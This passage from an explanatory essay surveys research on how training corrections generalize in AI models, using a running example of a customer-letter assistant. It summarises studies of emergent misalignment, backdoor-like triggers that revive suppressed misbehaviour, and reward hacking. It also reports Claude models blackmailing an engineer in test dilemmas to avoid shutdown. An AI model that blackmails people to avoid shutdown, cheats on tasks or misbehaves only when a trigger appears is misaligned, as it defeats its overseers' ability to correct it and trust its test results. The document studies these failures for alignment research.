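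These 6,000 examples of insecure code are the clearest measurement of how broadly a narrow lesson can change a model's behavior, although they weren't corrections and there were far more than a handful. When Betley and colleagues trained models on nearly identical code that the user had requested for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The apparent reason for writing the code had changed what the models learned.

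Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Even training on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates shift a good deal when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, so the exact figures call for some caution.

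Researchers disagree about why the lesson spreads. Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The first is that the model uses the training examples as evidence about who is writing. An assistant that slips security holes into code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would give bad answers on other subjects too. The second is that training changes whichever weights help with the task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour.

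Nadaf looked for signs of the malicious character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. He gave the model the same responses after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked the shared pattern during harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

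Blocking the pattern eliminated misalignment, which is good evidence that the pattern matters. But the result is less impressive because blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The framing of the code also didn't have the expected effect on the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the supposedly harmless educational version.

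Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They trained models in 12 combinations of model and dataset and tested them on 822 prompts from ordinary chatbot users. Before training, they measured how close each prompt was to the centre of the training data in the model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07.

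The gradient formula would predict this, since a lesson should reach prompts that share features with the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. However, for the three datasets of bad advice, prompts that leave more freedom in the answer also tended to lie closer to the training data, and such prompts may be easier to answer harmfully. Li and colleagues found no strong tendency of this kind for insecure code.

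The form of the training data also mattered a lot. When the same content was written as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which became more misaligned. If one evil character were behind both models' misalignment, removing the direction should have reduced it. When they instead told a model in its prompt to be evil, its answers had no relation to distance.

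The two explanations may overlap, because a character could be one of the features that prompts share. But Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single mechanism that any bad lesson would trigger. The more useful finding for the letter reviewer is that training seems to share the weakness of CIPHER's similarity search, because her edit will probably have the most effect on letters that the model represents similarly to the one she edited.

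Anthropic worries that training a model to follow even a well-meant rule can change the model's idea of its own character. Its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. If Claude were taught to follow that rule even when it did the person no good, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This fits what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, a theory that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil that behaviour. By the same reasoning, training on "never apologise" might make the letter assistant more evasive in general. The constitution cites the risk of such generalization as a reason for caution and reports no experiment on it, though the result with unpopular tastes suggests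 that harmless training data can have odd effects.

### Inoculation prompting and what it leaves behind

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to stop a model from generalizing unwanted behaviour it has learned. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," and they leave it out when people use the model. The idea is that bad behaviour is unsurprising after such an instruction, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to adopt it elsewhere.

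The method can also separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers that were both in a foreign language and entirely in capitals. When they added "You always capitalize your responses" during training, the models learned the language but mostly not the capitals. If the letter reviewer tends to shorten letters when she deletes apologies, the company could try adding "keep the letter short" during training, so that the assistant learns from the deleted apologies without learning to shorten every letter.

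However, the suppressed behaviour can return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five harmful datasets with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The share of misaligned answers rose from 1.2% without a system prompt to 48.1% with the training instruction. This isn't very surprising, since the instruction tells the model to be evil, but Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could also bring the misalignment back.

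A prompt's wording is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon and colleagues compared each prompt with the training instruction, both by text and by the model's internal state just before it answered. Internal similarity predicted misalignment better, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for two sizes of model, against 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. For capital letters the gap was much wider (0.90 and 0.92 against −0.24 and −0.19). They chose the layer where the relation was strongest, which inflates the internal-similarity correlations, and they haven't shown that internal similarity causes the behaviour to return.

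In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other remedies. They trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless examples and tested them first on ordinary questions, then on versions of those questions that included a cue from the harmful data.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
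| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4.1) | Under 2.1% | 31.2% with the same request |

Training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove the misalignment either. The models seemed aligned on the standard questions but were still misaligned when a prompt contained something code-like. Even training on the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

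Dubiński and colleagues point out that these remedies still often remove the misalignment that appears without a cue and make it less frequent when there is one. Inoculation left less misalignment when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or when the training data included reasoning. But if a company trained "never apologise" into its assistant by mistake and then tried to fix this by adding thousands of good letters to the training data, the assistant could pass a test on typical letters and still omit apologies from letters that resemble the original edits.

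### Lessons that stay too narrow

The opposite failure is just as common. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues count this among the earlier cases of misalignment that depends on context.

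Anthropic had encountered a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the researchers later added tool descriptions to such chats, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were not useful in any of the chats.

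Training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the misalignment tests, the obvious correction, lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The training data was about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude faced such a dilemma and didn't give in to temptation.

The researchers then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed that instruction before training. In the new responses, Claude explained why it wouldn't cheat, whereas before it had often just ignored the chance. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

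However, training a model on cases that resemble the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained differently. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

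Two other kinds of training carried further:

- **Ethical advice.** The user, not Claude, faces a dilemma, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of this improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an automated audit.
- **Documents and stories.** The researchers trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well, before the usual chat training. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

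Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to what it learned from the text it first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the test's story had a name other than Claude.

In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* evidently haven't solved the problem.

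Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found some contrary evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures such as deception and flattery. Although the agents tuned the methods to public benchmarks, the best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with long conversations. The agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once, which may have kept them from fitting any one too closely.

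Bad lessons seem to spread much more widely than good ones, partly because researchers judge them by different standards. When a model that used to give almost no misaligned answers starts giving them to 6% of unrelated questions, researchers see a striking case of spread. They are disappointed when a correction reduces a model's misalignment from 22% to 15%, because the aim was zero.

### Reasons or examples

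Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between 15% and 3%. Both sets of transcripts used the same kind of dilemma and showed Claude doing the right thing, so they differed mainly in how Claude explained itself. Results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to the same number of transcripts.

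The most important step in making the advice data was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But a rewrite can improve more than an answer's reasons, for example by making the advice more careful or honest, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

Explanations also don't fully account for which training carried over to the audits. The test-like dilemmas that brought the rate down to 1% came with careful explanations too, yet the model trained on them did worse on the audit than the one trained on advice. The situations in the advice data were more varied and less like the test, which may have mattered as much as the explanations.

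Training can generalize broadly even when the data contains no explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report experiments at OpenAI in which a model learned from scores alone. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, using written criteria for each conversation. On 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, this model did better than one that received only the usual training. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

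The effect depended on which quality was rewarded. In another experiment, which used conversations from many fields, rewarding answers only for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. When the beneficial traits were rewarded on the same conversations, seven of the ten improved significantly. So a correction can generalize without an explanation, as long as the scores consistently pick out the right quality, just as they have to separate fault from bills in the toy model.

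Beneficial training may also limit the damage from later harmful training. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their models to give bad medical advice, the score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07 for the model with beneficial training and by 0.46 for the comparison model. But the comparison model hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

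Adding reasons probably helps. Earlier results with GPT-3 also suggest this, since short explanations helped more than extra examples. But no one has shown in these experiments that reasons make a small correction generalize better. Even the efficient advice dataset contained three million tokens, and it taught general ethics rather than one company's policy on apologies. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with two smaller lines of Claude models, and they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

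The reviewer's reason for a correction may be most useful before training starts. If she removed an apology because "this was the customer's fault", a language model can use that reason to write hundreds of letters about wrong addresses and missed appointments where the apology should be removed, and hundreds about double charges where it should stay. She should read a few dozen of them before anyone trains on them, in case the model misread her wording and put some in the wrong group.

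## What the reviewer believes the system has learned

After her edit, the assistant redrafts the remaining letters. The reviewer opens a few about late payments, finds no apologies, and concludes that the assistant has learned her rule. But these letters would look the same if it had learned "never apologise" instead.

Her *mental model* of the assistant is what she believes about how it works and what it will do. It determines when she stops correcting and which letters she opens. A careful reviewer might check all 600 letters in which the customer was at fault, since her correction was about them. She would find no mistakes there either, because the 1,800 apologies that should have stayed are all missing from other letters, which she has no reason to open.

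People who teach a system look for its errors. Amershi and colleagues report that most users of Crayons, the image tool from the opening section, said they had concentrated on the parts of the picture it got wrong. The letter reviewer, however, can look only where she expects errors.

### Three systems that users misread

Lau gives an example from 2008 of users who believed a program had succeeded when it had failed. CoScripter recorded what someone did on a website, such as searching for houses, and turned it into a script of plain-English steps. To replay the script, it had to guess what each step meant on the current page. One wrong guess in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong, but CoScripter still reported that it had finished successfully. This confused users, and few of them watched closely enough to notice the failure.

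Lau's first guideline is that a system should detect its failures and handle them gracefully. This is hard for the letter assistant, because a system that has learned "never apologise" won't detect a failure when it removes an apology from a letter about a double charge.

She also recommends showing users a model they can understand, so that they can trust the system not to do anything unexpected. Another system, Sheepdog, learned to fix computer settings from recordings of experts, but it stored the result as a statistical model that nobody could read, so the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk, and even 99% accuracy isn't very reassuring when an error could do that much damage.

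SMARTedit, the text editor that keeps every rule that fits, described its rules, but users found descriptions such as "set the CharWeight to 1" (make the text bold) arcane. They would have preferred a summary like "delete all hyperlinks" to a list of small editing steps. A current language model could write such a summary, but users would still need to know whether it was accurate.

Lau's other guidelines concern control and effort:

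- **Make the system easy to correct.** SMARTedit's users wanted to change a rule directly instead of giving more examples, and correcting Sheepdog required a whole new recording.
- **Allow partial automation.** Users often know things about a task that the system doesn't, and they want to make their own changes along the way. Early versions of Sheepdog failed if an instant message popped up.
- **Consider whether the automation is worth the trouble.** Several CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand.

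Lau drew these lessons from user studies and informal feedback and gives no figures, so we can't tell from them how often users missed a failure. But the problem with CoScripter's success message could easily recur with a modern agent. If the letter assistant reports that it has applied the reviewer's correction to all the letters, she still doesn't know what change it made.

### Explanations that users can edit

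Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether people understand and correct a system better when it explains its predictions and they can edit the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it calculates

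score(folder) = P(folder) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder) × …

and chooses the folder with the higher score. P(folder) is the folder's share of the messages that the user has already sorted. The other terms come from counting words:

P(word | folder) = (actual count + virtual count) / (the same sum over all words)

The virtual count is normally 1, which prevents a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero. EluciDebug shows the probabilities as bars. Dragging a bar upwards raises the virtual count, so a user can change how much a word matters without finding more messages that contain it. She can also add or remove words and undo any of these changes. Arrows then show where the system has become more or less confident, and a grey background marks messages that her last action moved to the other topic.

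The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Participants started with 10 sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by sorting messages. Afterwards, everyone took a test on how such a system would sort 12 short messages and why.

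| Average result | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model test, total (0 to 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Words with an obvious link to the topic (0 to 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Words without an obvious link (0 to 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Effect of folder size (0 to 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages the participant labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy of the final system (F1 score, 0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

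Explanations improved people's understanding mostly when the system relied on words with no obvious link to a topic. When it relied on a sensible word, people without explanations did almost as well, probably because they would have chosen the same word themselves. The letter reviewer may similarly assume that the assistant considers who was at fault, because she does.

The test probably exaggerates the benefit. People who had used the explanations also had a chart of important words during the test that gave some of the answers. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although EluciDebug had explained its effect for each message.

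The explanations also roughly doubled how much each action improved the system. But the version people used started with only ten words. When the researchers later let the system use every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations did better, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. With equal numbers of actions, they never did better than the group with explanations. So explanations seem most useful when a person can make only a few corrections, like the letter reviewer.

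Editing a rule directly can still have effects the user doesn't expect. In an earlier study that Amershi and colleagues describe, people adjusted the words a text classifier used to make predictions. Most made it significantly more accurate, but they had trouble understanding why changing one word altered the predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

EluciDebug could give an accurate explanation because its whole method fits into two formulas. This isn't possible for a language model, which usually has to explain itself in words that may not match how it reached its answer.

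### More confidence without much more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they could also read GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Random guessing would give 50%.

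Newer models may explain themselves better than GPT-4, but the letter reviewer should still be careful about asking the assistant what it learned from her edit. A fluent answer could make her much more confident without making her much better at predicting the next letter.

Explanations can also influence how people correct a system. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 people teach a model to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the person's details, a second also saw the model's guess, and a third saw the guess with an explanation. The third group agreed with the model more often than the first, 62.9% of the time compared with 55.0% when the model had just started learning, and 60.0% compared with 47.9% when it was further along. This is worrying because people were shown the cases where the model was least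 certain.

The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy in people's answers, but twelve people per group is too few to rule one out. The explanations made people trust the beginner model less. Those who saw them rated their trust in it at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 3.14 in the group that saw only the details. Trust in the mature model was almost the same in both groups. The beginner model's reasons were often visibly odd, and one participant asked, "how is divorce a positive thing".

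An assistant that has learned a bad rule doesn't always give odd reasons, though. If it explains a late-payment letter with "I left out the apology, as you asked", the reviewer has no grounds to suspect a problem. To notice the bad rule, she would need to see the same explanation for a double-charge letter.

Seeing the system's guess can sometimes help the reviewer. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled data most accurately when they saw both enough context and the system's prediction. So showing the reviewer the customer's complaint next to the assistant's draft may work better than hiding the draft.

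### Whether the system seems to improve

People can also be wrong about whether their corrections are working. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. There was no system, and the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. About half of the participants corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from them, while the others only marked each image as right or wrong. Everyone saw 18 errors, but over the three rounds accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

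People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy was rising. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. Still, participants who saw accuracy rise by 20 points rated the change more positively than those who saw it stay the same.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended this study, reusing some of the data and adding new groups for a total of 107 people. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% for all of them. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Correcting the boxes no longer had a significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract still reports one. All groups thought the system had become less accurate over time.

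The same researchers then ran two experiments in which 144 and 94 people judged how a system sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time people thought it was rising. Even the group that gave no corrections and had no reason to expect an update thought this, so making corrections can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning, which it showed by highlighting important words.

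The letter reviewer also works with text, so she shouldn't rely much on a feeling that the letters are getting better. Counting errors in a random sample of letters from before and after her edit would give her better evidence.

Spending more time with a system may not help either. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports an experiment in which 246 people judged a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and flattery, before and after a ten-minute conversation. Without help, people's errors grew after the conversation. A display of measurements from inside the model reduced the errors and made people less overconfident. But the researchers also scored people's judgments against such measurements, so the display partly revealed the correct answers.

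### Guessing the rest from one answer

The reviewer has to judge thousands of letters from the few she reads. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make this kind of guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

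For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often expected similar questions to get similar results. For example, people who saw a model correctly track players' positions in a soccer match became more confident about a very similar question, which Llama-2 70B got wrong. Wrong answers seemed to change people's minds more often than right ones.

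To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's actual results. If b is a person's estimate that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

before the researchers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to recognising questions the model will get wrong. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when her estimate is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

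GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379), where even the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. Because GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, people had more reason to trust it, including on questions it would get wrong. The difference at 99% is small, and the researchers estimated b with a model of people's judgements, so the exact ranking isn't very important.

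Newer models may be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used some of a model's responses to predict others in three domains. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation for highly capable models, but did much worse for less capable ones. However, a statistical method made these predictions, and people may not do as well.

### When an improvement makes things worse

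Suppose the reviewer correctly believes that her assistant apologises too often when the customer is at fault and makes no other mistakes. She therefore checks the 600 letters where the customer is at fault, fixes them all and sends the rest unread.

The company then trains the assistant on her late-payment edit, and the assistant learns not to apologise in letters about bills. Suppose the only billing letters are the 300 about late payments and 200 about double charges.

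| Errors | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 300 | 0 |
| Customers' other mistakes | 300 | 300 |
| Double charges | 0 | 200 |
| Total in the assistant's drafts | 600 | 500 |
| Left after her usual check | 0 | 200 |

After the update, the assistant gets 95% of the 10,000 letters right, up from 94%, but 200 customers now get a bad letter, and before the update nobody did. The reviewer is working as carefully as before, but her knowledge of the assistant is out of date.

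Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019. An update can make an AI system more accurate and still hurt the combined performance of the system and its user, because the user has learned when to trust the old version. They call an update *compatible* if it fits the user's earlier experience, and they propose training that penalises new errors more heavily. In the letter example, of the 9,400 letters the old assistant got right, the new one still gets 9,200 right, or about 98%. A company that measured only average accuracy would miss the 200 new errors. C3PO's training on near-scope prompts could also help keep such letters unchanged.

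An update can also cause harm without introducing new errors, if it encourages people to use the system for more tasks. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics and end up with more wrong answers than she would from the first model, which she would have used only for arithmetic.

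### Showing the reviewer what changed

The assistant could show the reviewer the rule it learned, preview the letters that her edit would change, or ask her to predict what it will do before showing her the result. The table compares these three methods for two of the wrong rules from the opening section.

| What she gets | If it learned "never apologise" | If it learned the late-payment rule |
|---|---|---|
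| A readable rule | The rule has no condition | The condition is too narrow |
| A preview of changed letters | 2,400 letters change instead of 600 | 300 letters change, all of them correctly |
| A prediction to make first | She is wrong about a double-charge letter | She is wrong about a wrong-address letter |

The reviewer can check what the system has learned most quickly by reading a rule, provided the rule is accurate. She would probably spot the problem with "do not apologise to customers" before any letter went out. But agents can apply a correction more broadly than they recorded in their notes, and if the correction is in the model's weights, she has only the assistant's description of itself to rely on.

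The preview shows what the assistant does, however it describes its rule. If the rule is "never apologise", three out of four changed letters are wrong, so she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one mistake if she reads three at random. Her chance is much lower if the assistant lists the letters most similar to her edit first, because she would then start with the letters about late payments.

However, a preview of changed letters can't show her a letter that should have changed but didn't. If the assistant learned the late-payment rule, all 300 letters in the preview are right, and the 300 unwanted apologies are in letters the preview leaves out. She would also need to see some unchanged letters.

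Research on image search suggests that the examples a system shows people strongly affect how well they can judge and train it. CueFlik, a tool that Amershi and colleagues describe, learns a visual category from examples. Users judged the model's quality faster and trained better models when CueFlik showed them only the best and worst matches instead of a ranked list of every image. They did better still with a later version, which chose examples that both summarised what the tool had learned and would be useful to label. CueFlik could also let users undo changes and return to earlier models. One person compared working without this to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key", and users who had it reached better results in the same time.

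Asking the reviewer for a prediction first makes her say what she expects before the assistant's draft can influence her. This only helps if the letter is well chosen, because she would be right about every late-payment letter under either wrong rule, and each success would make her more confident. The assistant also shouldn't ask too often, or she may stop paying attention, as some of the robot's teachers did.

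Before she looks at the preview, she could write down how many letters she expects the rule to change. She may not know that the right number is 600, but she probably knows that most apologies go to customers who did nothing wrong. If the preview shows that all 2,400 apologies would disappear, she'll know the rule is too broad without opening a letter.

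## How a wrong correction spreads errors

A correction that changes 2,400 letters when only 600 needed changing does more harm than good, unless an unneeded apology is much worse than a missing one. Let s be the share of changed outputs that are in scope, and suppose that damaging an output costs c times as much as repairing one gains. The average gain per changed output is then

s − c × (1 − s)

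so the correction helps only if

s > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a damaged output, relative to the gain from a repaired one (c) | Share of changed outputs that must be in scope |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 75% |
| 10 | more than 91% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

"Never apologise" repairs 600 letters and damages 1,800, so its s is 25%. It would help overall only if removing a needed apology did less than a third as much harm as removing an unneeded one does good.

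The rule about bills from the previous section changed 300 late-payment letters correctly and 200 double-charge letters wrongly, so its s is 60%. The rule helps if c is 1 but does more harm than good once c exceeds 1.5. A customer who was charged twice and gets no apology may well be that much angrier than a late payer is pleased. The late-payment rule has an s of 100%. It leaves 300 unwanted apologies in place but can't do harm at any value of c, so a rule that is too narrow is safer when c is high.

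The formula counts each changed output once. It therefore underestimates the harm when one wrong output leads to others.

### Fixes that help only locally

Interactive tools encourage people to fix the error in front of them and see whether the score goes up. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested whether such fixes improve a model overall. People chose which words a model should use to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

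In the first study, 100 crowdworkers judged 56 words each. For each word, they saw ten review snippets containing it and two scores for how well the model supposedly did with and without it. The researchers had invented the scores, so some contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the score was 52 with the word and 94 without it. The scores influenced people's judgments, but their own sense of the word influenced them about three times as much. They took longer when the scores conflicted with that sense.

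The second study used a real model and 25 people with some training or experience in machine learning. Each person's model learned from 400 reviews, and the scores came from another 100. Each time a person decided to remove a word, the system retrained the model and updated the scores. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

| Average F1 score (0 to 1) | Before | After 56 decisions |
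|---|---|---|
| On the 100 reviews behind the scores people saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| On the 2,500 held-out reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The drop on the held-out reviews could be chance (p = 0.23), but those reviews showed no sign of the improvement that people had seen on the screen. The score on the screen came from only 100 reviews, so a few unusual ones can raise it when someone removes a useful word, and each person made 56 decisions using the same 100. Even when someone's model ended up better, its score went up and down along the way. The researchers couldn't find anything that the people with better models had done differently.

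They then simulated users in 97,200 runs, with three datasets, three learning algorithms and several ways of choosing changes. The changes produced no reliable average gain, whether the simulated user relied on the words' meaning, the scores or both. They tended to help models built from 500 examples and hurt those built from 5,000, probably because a person's knowledge adds more when the model has little training data. A current language model could resemble either group, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of text but very few of this company's letters.

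Wu and colleagues stress that they aren't claiming interactive machine learning fails. They tested only the choice of features in text classification, their participants had no explanation of how the model worked, and the model applied every decision. EluciDebug's users, who had explanations and could adjust a word's importance gradually, generally improved their models. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a person's changes as uncertain evidence, and asking people to check training data and analyse errors instead of tuning details.

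The letter reviewer could make the same mistake by adjusting her assistant until all forty letters on her desk are right. The other 9,960 letters may not improve, and may even get worse.

### Corrections that interfere with each other

Two corrections can both be right and still cause errors when a system learns them together. Suppose the reviewer has taught her assistant not to apologise to customers who pay late. She then notices that it doesn't apologise for late deliveries, so she adds apologies to a few of those letters. If the assistant links the apologies to the word "late", it may start apologising for late payments again.

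A correction can cause errors elsewhere if the model applies it too broadly. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) calls this *interference*. In its example, a user teaches a model that religion doesn't indicate positive or negative feeling, so "I'm Muslim" should be neutral. After enough neutral examples, the model may treat every sentence about religion as neutral, including "I love Islam". That breaks another user's rule that "love" is positive.

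A small calculation shows how this can happen even when every example is correct. Suppose a model adds up the weights of the features present and, of all the weights that fit its examples, chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. The correct weights are 2 for feature B and 0 for features A and C.

| Examples so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together give 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
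| B and C together also give 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| C alone gives 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The second example makes the model wrong about C, which it had right before. The third example fixes all the weights, but someone has to think to ask about C.

Khani and Ribeiro's method, CoAlign, finds such questions automatically. It trains a small *local* model for each concept, such as the one about religion, and a *global* model on everything. A language model then writes new sentences on which the local and global models disagree, and the user labels them. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong, and the process continues until the two agree. CoAlign then compares the global model with the local models for all earlier concepts, and the user labels more sentences where there are new disagreements. This is similar to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after changing a program.

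The researchers tried this on a model that detects duplicate questions. They first taught it that "a positive person" means the same as "a person who is not negative". They then taught it that an added word can change a question, as when "a photographer" becomes "an accredited photographer". Afterwards, they checked 50 question pairs from the first concept for which the model's answer had changed after it learned the second. With CoAlign's training data, 7 answers had gone from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. With data from an earlier tool, AdaTest, 24 had gone from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. These counts leave out pairs that were invalid or unclear.

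Learning a second concept can also improve the first. With two more closely related concepts, CoAlign's data fixed 20 of 50 changed answers and broke 9. Khani and Ribeiro give the example of a model that recognises bananas by their colour, which works until someone introduces corn and the model has to find a better way.

CoAlign also helped when the starting examples were misleading. In one test on product reviews, all the starting examples that mentioned "battery life" were positive and all that mentioned "my skin" were negative. Adding more reviews of this kind raised accuracy on similar reviews to 98.6%, but lowered it on battery and skin reviews in general from 82.6% to 80.7%. With the same number of added examples, CoAlign reached 94.5% on the general set. A second model supplied the labels in place of a user.

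The experiments covered only classification, and the numbers are dated because the language model was GPT-3. Rechecking old corrections after each new one still makes sense with a current model, but it can't settle a real disagreement. If one reviewer wants an apology when the company cuts off a customer who hasn't paid, and another doesn't, more examples won't help until somebody decides whether to apologize. Even one person may be unsure. In a pilot with four users, each eventually reached sentences they didn't know how to label.

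### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

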